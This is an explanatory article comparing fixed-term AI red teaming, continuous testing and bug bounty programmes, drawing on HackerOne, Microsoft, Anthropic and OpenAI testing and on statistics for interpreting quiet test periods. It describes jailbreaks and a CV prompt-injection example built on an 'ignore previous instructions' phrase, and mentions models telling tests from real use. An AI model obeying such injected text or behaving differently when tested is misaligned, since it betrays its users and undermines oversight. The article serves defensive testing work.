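# Fixed-term and continuous AI red teaming, and how each works alongside a bug bounty programme

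## The three arrangements and how they differ

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its flaws. It is done both by companies that develop AI models and by companies that build products on other firms' models. They organise the work in three ways: they commission a team for a few weeks, they keep testing with no end date, or they run a standing programme through which outsiders report flaws, often for money. A company can use all three at once, but must then decide which flaws it expects each to catch.

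According to CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, the term "red teaming" became popular in the United States through Cold War military simulations, in which red stood for the enemy team and blue for the home team. Security professionals later adopted it for attempts to break into buildings and computer networks, and AI developers borrowed it from them. This borrowing left the term loosely defined. When the Biden administration's executive order on AI called for red-teaming tests, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) criticised the idea as "strikingly vague" at that level of description. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had conceded in 2023 that the term lacked a clear definition.

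### Attacks and safeguards

Official definitions have since converged somewhat. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, defines AI red teaming as a structured testing effort, often using adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, including undesirable behaviour and the risk of misuse. This is broader than penetration testing, in which authorised experts or software simulate cyberattacks on a network or application. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI red teams often look for inputs that make a model behave badly, and such an input may not involve a break-in. For example, a retailer that pays five people to spend an afternoon trying to talk its support chatbot into giving refunds against store policy is running a small red-team exercise.

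A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. They also add classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they rate as harmful. The retailer might use a simpler safeguard, such as requiring an employee to approve any refund above £50.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should prevent. In *Recap*, Sherrets quotes a harmless example from a question session at HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for clients and also sells them red teaming. Someone told a chatbot to say yes to any offer, then got it to agree to sell a car. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, which makes it far more serious than one that works on a single request.

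In a prompt injection attack, instructions hidden in content that an AI system reads turn the system against its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 UK National Cyber Security Centre post by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate uses hidden text to tell the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. NIST calls this form indirect because the attacker works through a document or web page. It also recognises a direct form, in which the attacker is the user.

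Practitioners disagree on how to distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection. In the session that Sherrets wrote up, the security researcher Joseph Thacker said that a jailbreak defeats the wishes of the company that built the model, while prompt injection defeats the wishes of whoever built a product on it. By that definition the car sale was a prompt injection, but another speaker in the session had just called it a jailbreak. For organising tests, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by the user from attacks on the user, because they require different testers, access and repairs.

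### The arrangements

A fixed-term engagement is a red-team exercise with an agreed scope, team, start date and end date, usually some weeks apart. The owner knows in advance how many people will work on it, for how many days, and which version of which system they will test. Because the team is contracted to do the work, its final report can include what it tried without success as well as its findings (flaws that someone has reported and the owner has confirmed).

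Continuous testing has no end date. Automated attackers, people with ongoing access to the system, or both can carry it out. It is especially well suited to regression testing, in which a tester or a program replays a past finding after each change to check that the flaw has not returned.

A vulnerability disclosure programme is a standing channel through which outsiders can report flaws under set rules. It becomes a bug bounty programme when it pays for valid reports. The rules may include safe harbour, a promise not to sue, report or ban people who follow them and test in good faith. The owner can also run a campaign within the programme to draw attention to a new release. A campaign has its own target, rewards and end date.

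Bug bounties came to AI from ordinary software. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) proposed bounties for bias and safety problems in AI systems, and found that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, for reporting such problems. They described red teaming as a use of internal resources and bounties as a route for people outside. Companies now hire outsiders for red teaming too, but red teamers are still obliged to test, whereas a bounty programme is always open and nobody has to test on any given day. A month without reports may mean that many skilled people attacked the system and failed, or that nobody tried. The owner often can't tell which, because outsiders report their successes and have no reason to write up failed attempts. Brundage and colleagues warned that the bounty-hunting community might be too small to give strong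 assurance, and a lack of reports alone doesn't show whether it is.

Bug bounty submissions also need triage, which means checking reports, removing duplicates, rating severity and sending each report to the team that can fix the flaw. Someone has to review every submission, including the many that earn no payment. According to Sophos' *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the security company's public programme drew 7,091 submissions after its launch in December 2017 and paid out for 1,343 vulnerabilities, a little under one in five.

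The table sets out the usual form of each arrangement. Individual contracts and programmes depart from it.

| | Fixed-term engagement | Continuous testing | Disclosure or bounty programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A chosen team, in-house or hired, often with software tools | Automated attackers, people with lasting access, or both | Any outsider who accepts the rules; only invited people in a private programme |
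| Access | Set by the contract; can include unreleased versions and internal documents | Lasting, on terms that the owner sets | Usually what an ordinary user has; sometimes more for invited testers |
| Target | One version, frozen or nearly so | Each version as the system changes | Whatever is live that day |
| Payment | A fee for the work, sometimes with rewards for findings | Salaries, a retainer, or the cost of software and computing | A reward for each valid report, or none in an unpaid programme |
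| Coverage | Deep within the scope, absent after the end date | Repeated and regular, but limited to what the testers or software try | Potentially very wide, but uneven and without any promise of effort |
| Output | A report of findings and, if the contract asks for it, of failed attempts | A stream of findings, regression results and trends | Separate reports of suspected flaws, with little trace of failed attempts |

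### What "continuous" can mean

Sellers use the word "continuous" for quite different services. On Amazon's AWS marketplace, HackerOne advertises its bounty as "continuous security testing" and its short challenges as "time-bound". Bozdemir's *How to Choose the Right AI Testing Approach*, also written for HackerOne, uses the word for a bundle of scheduled red-team exercises, an ongoing bounty and automated tests that track how a model's behaviour drifts between exercises. Only the automated tests can run around the clock, because the exercises stop and start and the bounty may have no activity for weeks.

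The word "continuous" blurs the distinction between whether testing has an end date and whether people or software do it. Any combination is possible. A company can run an automated attack tool against its chatbot for the weekend before a launch, or keep a few human testers on contract indefinitely. HackerOne's current service, *H1 AI Red Teaming*, combines human researchers with software agents that carry out part of the attack, in fixed engagements of 15 or 30 days.

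Some benefits come from having no end date, and others depend on who does the testing. Having no end date lets either people or software keep testing the system as it changes. Software makes tests easy to repeat, whether it runs for a night or a year. The usual argument for human testers is originality, and HackerOne claims that automated tools can test only for what they have been set up to look for. HackerOne has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells access to human researchers. The claim also fits tools that run a fixed list of known attacks better than it fits AI agents, which HackerOne now includes in every engagement. A buyer offered "continuous" testing would do well to also ask how many hours of attacks the provider has promised.

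### Why AI complicates the choice

Conventional software usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same state, but a language model may not. It generates text piece by piece from probabilities, so an attack that fails once can succeed when repeated. NIST lists this intrinsic randomness among the difficulties of using formal verification to protect models from tampering.

One failed attack is poor evidence of safety. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, the success rate of prompt injection reaches about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent and each had the same chance of success, p, then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.5, and p would be about 6.7%. A tester who tried once would see the safeguard hold about 93 times in 100. The 6.7% is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn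 from their failures, and some systems are weaker than others. A short engagement still has to spend part of its time on repeated attempts, which automated testing can supply at low cost.

AI systems can also change quickly. The retailer can rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that its chatbot receives before every conversation, in a few minutes, and its supplier can replace the underlying model. Either can happen without a change to the retailer's own code, which is what conventional security teams are used to watching. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI capability come increasingly from techniques applied after a model's initial training, so a developer can alter a model's behaviour considerably without building a new one from scratch. A fixed-term engagement gives evidence about the version that the team attacked. If a later update introduces a flaw,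 the exposure time, which runs from a flaw's appearance in a live system to its repair, begins after the testers have left.

A frozen target makes results easier to interpret. When the system doesn't change, the team can repeat an attack, change one thing and learn what made the difference, and the owner can compare results before and after a repair. If the system keeps changing, a replayed attack may fail because the repair worked or because something else changed. However, Bengio and colleagues find that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use. They are mainly concerned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, but their finding is also a reason not to assume that a test copy behaves exactly like the live product.

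The most difficult way AI systems differ from ordinary software is that some of their flaws may have no complete fix. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into, say, a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database never treats what a visitor types as an instruction. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts what comes next, so he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. Blocking known phrases does not help much, because attackers can reword an attack endlessly.

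His argument is about prompt injection and does not by itself prove that every jailbreak is equally permanent. It also does not make defence futile. The second 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* recorded falling success rates for prompt-injection attacks as training methods improved. David C recommends limits outside the model, so that a system that reads emails from strangers does not hold powers its owner would refuse to those strangers. The retailer's £50 rule is one such limit, because it caps the loss however cleverly someone talks to the chatbot.

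A bounty report on conventional software often leads to a patch that closes the flaw, but in an AI system the patch may only lower the attack's success rate, or block one wording and not similar ones. The organiser of a testing programme therefore needs someone to keep measuring after a patch, which is an argument for regression tests with no end date. Someone also has to decide whether a reworded attack is a new finding or an old one, and under a bounty that decision affects what the organiser pays.

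### HackerOne's claim about duration and pairing

*An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, by Rice, Sherrets and Prins, is one of the few published statements on how long AI red teaming should last and how it combines with a bug bounty. HackerOne sells both. The playbook was written soon after the Biden order, so it dates from about the end of 2023. It reports that engagements of 15 to 60 days "work best" for assessing specific aspects of AI safety. It adds that in at least "a handful" of cases a client adopted an engagement with no end date, and that this form "pairs well" with an existing bug bounty programme.

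This is a seller's experience, not a controlled comparison, and later sections test it against other evidence. Rice and colleagues do not say how many engagements lie behind the 15-to-60-day range, or what happened in shorter and longer ones. They do not define "pairs well", which could mean more distinct flaws, fewer duplicate reports or satisfied customers. The clients who chose open-ended testing may also have already differed from the rest, with larger budgets or security teams better able to handle a steady flow of reports. Separating the effect of the schedule from the effect of the client would require giving similar systems the same hours of testing under each schedule, with and without a bounty alongside.

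Their reasoning is also odd, because they prefer time-limited engagements on the grounds that AI technology is evolving so quickly, but rapid change is also the main argument for continuous red teaming. These positions are compatible only if a short engagement answers a narrow question about one version and some other form of monitoring covers later versions.

HackerOne's later practice is consistent with this. Its current red-teaming service offers engagements of 15 or 30 days, the lower half of the old range. *Responsible AI at HackerOne* (HackerOne, 2026) describes how, for its own products, the company keeps its AI system within its standing bounty and runs targeted tests, including red teaming, when it introduces new capabilities. This also pairs a bounty with testing, but the tests are tied to releases, whereas the playbook recommended open-ended red teaming alongside a bounty.

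## How a fixed-term red-team engagement runs

A fixed-term engagement includes scoping and reporting as well as testing. HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* describes a service with about a week of scoping, 15 or 30 days of testing, and about a week of report writing. In calendar days, that is roughly a month for the short version and six weeks for the long one, before any repairs. The guide is written for customers, so it describes how an engagement ought to go. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is an account by Microsoft's in-house red team, which was not selling the service. By October 2024 the team had run over 80 operations on more than 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 24% of those products were models. The rest were apps, plugins and AI assistants built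 around models, which is also what most companies that buy red teaming have to test.

### Scope, threat model and test plan

The owner and the testers first agree on what the testers may attack. An AI product usually has several layers, including the model, the user interface, the connections to other software, and services from outside suppliers. HackerOne asks customers to list what is off limits as well as what is in scope. The retailer with the refund chatbot might include the chatbot and its refund tool but exclude the payment processor, because it belongs to another company that has not given permission.

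The next step is the threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, how, and what harm could result. A HackerOne adviser runs a workshop with the client's staff, asks for their "nightmare scenarios" and turns them into a test plan with success criteria. Microsoft's team also starts with the harm and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting with a list of attack techniques.

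By working backwards from harm, the team can also decide what to leave out. A small model with only basic knowledge of chemistry may not need testing for help with chemical weapons. Risk depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. The same model poses far greater risks when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories.

Microsoft's threat models include people who mean no harm. In one operation, the team played distressed users to see how a chatbot would respond. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to obtain it. The retailer's chatbot might wrongly tell an honest customer that a faulty kettle doesn't qualify for a refund, and a test plan containing only attacks would miss this.

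The planners then turn each worry into an outcome that a tester can try to produce, which HackerOne calls a "flag". The retailer could set a flag for any refund above £50 that goes through without an employee's approval. Flags make success easy to recognise, but they only cover harms the planners thought of.

### Testers, pay and access

In their playbook, Rice and colleagues recommend teams of 15 to 25 people with varied backgrounds. At the time, HackerOne had over 750 active hackers who specialised in AI, just over 90 of whom had taken part in its AI red teaming. It now selects from more than a thousand, choosing them for skills that fit the threat model and, if the client asks, for their location or demographic background.

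Teams need specialists partly to judge the outputs that other testers obtain. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a language model can grade outputs for simple problems such as hate speech, but is less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. A tester without the right training may be unable to tell whether a long, confident answer about a pathogen is dangerous or nonsense.

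HackerOne pays testers a fixed fee for taking part plus rewards for results, which Rice and colleagues call the most effective arrangement they have tried. The fee pays for work that produces no results, and the rewards give testers a reason to keep looking once they have found the easy flaws. HackerOne suggests a fixed reward for each flag, since there may be several ways to reach it, and higher rewards for universal jailbreaks.

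OpenAI pays its outside assessors differently, promising in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that no payment will ever depend on an assessment's results. These assessors mostly judge how capable a model is or review the company's methods. OpenAI distinguishes this work from red teaming, which stress-tests particular safeguards. The difference in pay makes sense because the owner can check a reported flaw by reproducing it, whereas a bonus for declaring a model dangerous would give an assessor a reason to exaggerate.

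The contract also sets how much access testers have to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internal workings. White-box access lets testers inspect those workings fully and retrain the model. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability.

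Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple techniques often worked as well as attacks computed from a model's internals, and sometimes better. The case for deeper access still holds, because the two papers mostly address different questions. Testers need little more than a customer's account to find out what a dishonest customer could do to the retailer's chatbot, but they may need access to a new model behind its safeguards to find out the worst it could do. Documents save time at any level of access. HackerOne recommends giving testers system diagrams, model versions and a list of known safeguards so that they don't spend the first week working these out.

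For some tests, OpenAI supplies early versions of a model, or "helpful-only" versions that answer even harmful requests, so that testers can assess the model's capabilities separately from its safeguards. Offering such a version to everyone who signs up for a bounty would be too risky. A small team under contract is a more manageable risk, and the developer can issue temporary accounts that switch off automatically, one of the controls that Charnock and colleagues suggest. Confidentiality can also limit what the public learns about the work, because OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish.

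### The testing window

HackerOne recommends testing a separate copy of the product that behaves like the live version, changing it as little as possible during the engagement and logging what the testers do. A HackerOne adviser helps the client judge reports as they arrive. If two testers disagree about whether a rude joke from the chatbot breaks the rules, they need an answer that week rather than in the final report.

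Microsoft's team also uses its open-source tool, PyRIT, which can generate variations of an input, send them to a system and grade the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe it as support for human testers, and they still labelled some results by hand. To test an image generator for gender stereotypes, they sent each prompt 50 times and recorded the gender of the people in the pictures. The repetition let them measure how often the generator produced a stereotype, such as a male boss with a female secretary, which a single picture could not show.

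Rice and colleagues report one engagement in which 18 testers made 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and over 100 in two weeks. If the total was 101 over 14 days, about a quarter of the findings came on the first day and the other 75 came at an average of just under six a day. A fast start is to be expected, because testers first try techniques that have worked elsewhere and find the easiest flaws early.

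However, these figures don't show how fast the team was still making findings when the engagement ended. If the 75 later findings came at a steady rate, the team was still making almost six a day, and a third week would probably have produced dozens more. The total would be the same if the daily count fell by about a quarter each day, but by the last day the team would have been making about one finding every two days. Without daily counts, a buyer can't tell which is closer to the truth, or whether two weeks was long enough.

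Rice and colleagues don't give severities either, so the 26 early findings could all have been minor, and the most serious finding could have come on day 13. They also don't say how many hours people worked, or whether two routes to the same forbidden output counted as two findings.

A single finding can matter more than a hundred others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the document on testing and safeguards released with the model in April 2026, describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. The institute's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which counts as one finding but worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them.

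### Report, repair and retest

Confirming a finding can be harder in AI than in ordinary software. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that when a model produces a harmful output, the team may not know how often the same input would produce it, why the model responded that way, or what similar inputs would do. People may also disagree about whether the output is harmful. The same paper describes a more conventional case, in which an outdated component of a video-processing product could have let an attacker reach internal systems. The product's owners updated the component and cut it off from the network. Anyone could then check that the new version was in place, but there is no real equivalent of that check for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad advice.

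HackerOne says its final report covers the threat model, the failures and successful jailbreaks the testers found, and recommendations. It doesn't mention unsuccessful attempts, so a client who wants a record of them, and of the hours spent on each objective, should ask for one in the contract. Much of this could come from the activity logs with little extra work.

Red teams usually leave repairs to others. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them. HackerOne offers advice and retesting, but warns that many safety flaws need something broader than a code fix, such as retraining the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a repair can introduce new risks. A retest therefore has to look for new flaws as well as old ones. They favour repeated rounds of attack and repair over a single round of red teaming, and used this approach on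 Microsoft's Phi-3 language models. Their paper suggests that one engagement is rarely enough, but it doesn't report how long each operation lasted, so it can't confirm HackerOne's choice of 15 or 30 days.

A retest can fail to confirm a fix, as happened with GPT-5.5. After UK AISI reported its jailbreak, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards. The version it then gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from its separate external red-team campaigns. That is good evidence about those jailbreaks, but it doesn't replace the failed retest or show how the safeguards would handle a new attack.

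Findings can still be useful after the red team has left. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, the company replayed jailbreaks from previous testing periods as regression tests and ran new rounds of automated attacks. According to OpenAI's announcement, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That left other safeguards to stop the requests Astra did not refuse, about one in twelve.

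### What a fixed term does well, and where it fails

The main advantage of a fixed term is that people with rare skills can commit to it. A virologist may be willing to spend two weeks attacking a model but not to stay on call all year. The model's owner can also assign staff to answer questions for those two weeks and keep the test copy unchanged. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside testing takes up the developer's staff time, which is a reason to concentrate it in a short period.

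Timing matters just as much, because a developer who gets the results before launch can still retrain the model, strengthen a classifier or delay the release. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic had earlier given government researchers access to systems at several stages of development, and their findings led to changes in its defences. UK AISI did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. It could still find flaws afterwards, but it was too late to influence the safeguards at launch.

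A fixed scope keeps the effort focused but can exclude the most important flaw. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that teams that attack only the model may miss weaknesses in the software around it, such as the outdated video component. A model may also turn out to have new abilities that nobody included in the threat model. An owner can reduce the risk of missing such problems by reserving some hours for whatever the testers find suspicious. Reserving time can't remove the risk, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* warns that presenting red teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to "security theater".

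The report also covers only the version the team attacked. If the retailer lets the chatbot edit delivery addresses the following week, customers will be using a tool the team hasn't tested.

### When the launch date sets the length

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), the report drew on eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* compares six months for GPT-4 with days for o3, which was then about to be released. The sources attributed the cut to competition with other developers.

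OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The report also raised the problem of checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during development. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a former technical employee who called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

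*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, compiled by miclchen, quotes the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research, with spot checks by a person, so any single entry could be wrong, but two entries match other sources. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, confirms that it received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before release, and Charnock and colleagues also give less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other testers in the table are Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, and CAISI, the US government's counterpart to UK AISI.

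| Model and release | Outside tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
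| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | A one-week window |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods are short, and all but GPT-5's and perhaps o3's are well below the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most such tests. But the comparison with GPT-4 is weaker than the headline suggests. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, and miclchen found no statement of how long any of them had access. Several months of preparation and testing by many people isn't directly comparable to one organisation's days with a nearly finished model. The periods haven't steadily shortened either, since METR had longer with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.5. Anthropic's periods are as short as OpenAI's, so the pressure isn't limited to OpenAI.

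Most of the tests in the table measured dangerous abilities or behaviour rather than the strength of safeguards, but a launch date constrains both kinds of work. Charnock and colleagues argue that longer periods let testers design methods for a particular model, repeat tests and correct mistakes, but require more staff time and may delay release. Testers who lack that time may have to forgo a formal assessment, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6 when it expected that the experiments it needed would take significant time to develop.

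OpenAI's reply about automation therefore addresses only part of the complaint. Software can run existing tests much faster, but the tests Apollo wanted did not yet exist. The claim about nearly identical checkpoints is also hard for outsiders to check, and the failed retest of GPT-5.5 shows that a configuration error can matter even when the model hasn't changed. A developer with a fixed launch date could ease the problem by agreeing the scope and building the tests while it is still training the model. The final days would then be free for attacking the version it intends to release and retesting it after fixes.

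## What a test period with few or no findings can show

When a test ends without a serious finding, the safeguard may be strong, or the testers may have needed more time or skill. Two tests that Anthropic ran on the same kind of safeguard show how hard it is to tell which. The first lasted two months, and testers found no universal jailbreak. The second lasted a week, and testers had found none in the first five days either.

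The safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, consists of classifiers that Anthropic trained largely on examples a language model wrote from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the guarded model may and may not discuss. One classifier reads the user's input, and another reads the answer as the guarded model writes it and can cut it off partway.

### Anthropic's two tests

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two-month test, an invitation-only bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had to find one jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted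 if it had at least half the detail that the model gave without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 because it rewarded partial success, which was common. Nine reports answered more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. Over 30 reports answered the easiest question, and only four answered the hardest.

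One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a fault in the deployment, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it, and didn't count it against the classifiers. That is a fair way to judge the classifiers, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

The second test was a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025, described in an Anthropic post with the same title as the paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Participants had to get through eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on days six and seven. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses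 to the Test*, the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

| | Two-month test | February 2025 demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry, after learning which answers had passed | An automatic grader |
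| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 and $20,000 prizes, announced on the third day |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline case |

The two tests probably also used different classifiers. The two-month test used a prototype that would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it easier to defend but close to useless as a product. Anthropic had since built a version for chemical weapons that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic doesn't specify in its post which version the demo used, but the demo also covered chemical weapons. If it used the newer classifiers, participants were attacking a system much closer to a usable product, with faster feedback and fewer questions to answer.

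### The rule of three

Even if the two systems had been identical, the first result would not have ruled out the second. The calculation assumes that every hour of testing has the same small chance, p, of producing a success, and that the hours are independent. The chance of getting through n hours with no success is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet test, set this chance at 5%:

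(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The value 3/n is a 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in 20 would go that long without a finding.

For 3,000 hours without a success, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one success per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the demo's 3,700 hours would produce 3.7 universal jailbreaks on average. The demo produced one, or two counting the borderline case, which is well within the bound from the earlier test.

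The figure of 3,000 hours is cautious. Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs and participants' reports of their own hours. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Using the central estimate lowers the bound to about one success per 1,570 hours, which still allows 2.4 successes in the demo. Using the top of the interval, 7,417 hours, still allows 1.5.

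Suppose the true rate in both tests was the one seen in the demo, one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours. A test of 3,000 hours would then find none about 44% of the time, and a test of 4,720 hours about 28% of the time. The two-month test therefore had a fair chance of finding no universal jailbreak even if its system was as vulnerable as the one in the demo.

Halving the bound takes twice as many hours of testing without a success. Lowering it to one success per 10,000 hours would take 30,000 such hours, or about 15 people working full time for a year. The same formula works for conversations. If the retailer's testers hold 300 conversations with the refund chatbot and see no improper refund, the true rate could still be one in 100. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month might then be making 100 improper refunds a month.

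### If the demo had stopped after day five

If Anthropic had planned a five-day demo, it would have announced that hundreds of people had attacked the system and nobody had cleared all eight levels. If participants spread their effort evenly over the week, they had put in about 2,640 of the 3,700 hours by the end of day five. With no successes in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one success per 880 hours, or about 1.2 successes in the remaining 1,060 hours.

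Four people succeeded in that time. With an average of 1.2, the chance of four or more successes is

1 − e^(−1.2) × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2²/2 + 1.2³/6) ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. That is the chance at the highest rate the bound permits, and any lower rate makes four successes less likely still. Either something unusual happened or the assumption of a constant rate was wrong.

The interpretation depends largely on what counts as a success. If only universal jailbreaks count, there was one, and an average of 1.2 gives a 70% chance of at least one. If the borderline case also counts, there were two, and the chance of two or more is about 34%. A five-day test would have given a reasonable picture of the risk of a universal jailbreak, but a poor one of the risk that somebody would get all eight answers by any method.

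There are good reasons to doubt that the rate was constant. Participants had to clear the other seven levels before they could clear the eighth, so successes would tend to come late even if participants never got better at the task. They probably did get better, since they could see the grade for each attempt and adjust.

The participants' incentives changed too, because Anthropic announced the cash prizes on 5 February, the third day. People who came for the money had less of the week left to work. Days six and seven were also a Saturday and a Sunday, when people with jobs have more time. Anthropic didn't publish hours for each day, so nobody outside the company can check whether effort rose at the weekend. It would have had to rise a lot to explain everything. For the bound to allow four successes on average, participants would have had to work about 2,100 of the 3,700 hours in the last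 two days.

Adding up hours across people is also a problem because the rule of three treats 3,000 people working for an hour each the same as 100 people working for 30 hours each. An attack that takes a week to develop will never turn up if each person works for only an hour. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later test of the same two-classifier design in which participants did find universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours on average by their own estimates. In the two-month test, 3,000 hours came to about 16 per active participant, or 26 on the central estimate. Many participants may have stopped before a universal jailbreak became likely.

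Partial progress can be more informative than a count of zero successes. Six people in the demo passed question seven, and four of them went on to pass question eight. If several had reached question six or seven by day five, the people running the demo had good reason to expect a breakthrough, whatever the rule of three implied. If a buyer asks for a record of failed attempts, the record should therefore include how far the best attempt at each objective got.

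### Why each new flaw takes longer to find

Most tests produce some findings, and the owner then has to judge how many flaws remain. A discovery curve, which plots the number of distinct flaws found against the effort spent, helps the owner do so. It usually rises steeply and then flattens as testers increasingly rediscover the same flaws.

A hypothetical product has 30 flaws. Testers find each of the ten easiest on average once per 10 hours, each of the next ten once per 100 hours, and each of the ten hardest once per 1,000 hours. The chance of finding a flaw with rate r at least once in t hours is 1 − e^(−rt), and adding these chances for all 30 flaws gives the expected number of different flaws found.

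| Hours of testing | Distinct flaws found, on average | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.4 | 22.6 |
| 100 | 17.3 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 26.3 | 3.7 |

Each tenfold increase in testing effort uncovers nine or ten more flaws. Testers find a flaw about every 80 minutes in the first 10 hours, but only one every 100 hours between hours 100 and 1,000. An owner who watched only the daily count would see it fall almost to zero while more than a third of the flaws remained.

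Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing* (2020), found the same pattern in conventional software. They studied fuzzers, which feed automatically generated inputs to other programs to try to crash them. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But the number of machines needed to find additional bugs in the same time grows exponentially with the number of those bugs. Human testers choose their next attempt more cleverly than a fuzzer does, so the exact relationship may not hold for a red team, but a red team still exhausts the easy flaws first.

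Repeated findings help show how likely a test is to turn up more new flaws. A method that goes back to Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next report will describe a new flaw by dividing the number of flaws reported exactly once by the total number of reports. If testers file 60 valid reports and six flaws appear exactly once, that chance is about one in ten. This is a reason to record duplicates even if they earn no reward.

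A flat curve of cumulative findings shows only that the testers and methods used have stopped finding new flaws. Fifteen testers with similar backgrounds may run out of ideas while many flaws remain, and a sixteenth with a different approach can find more.

### From a small test to full deployment

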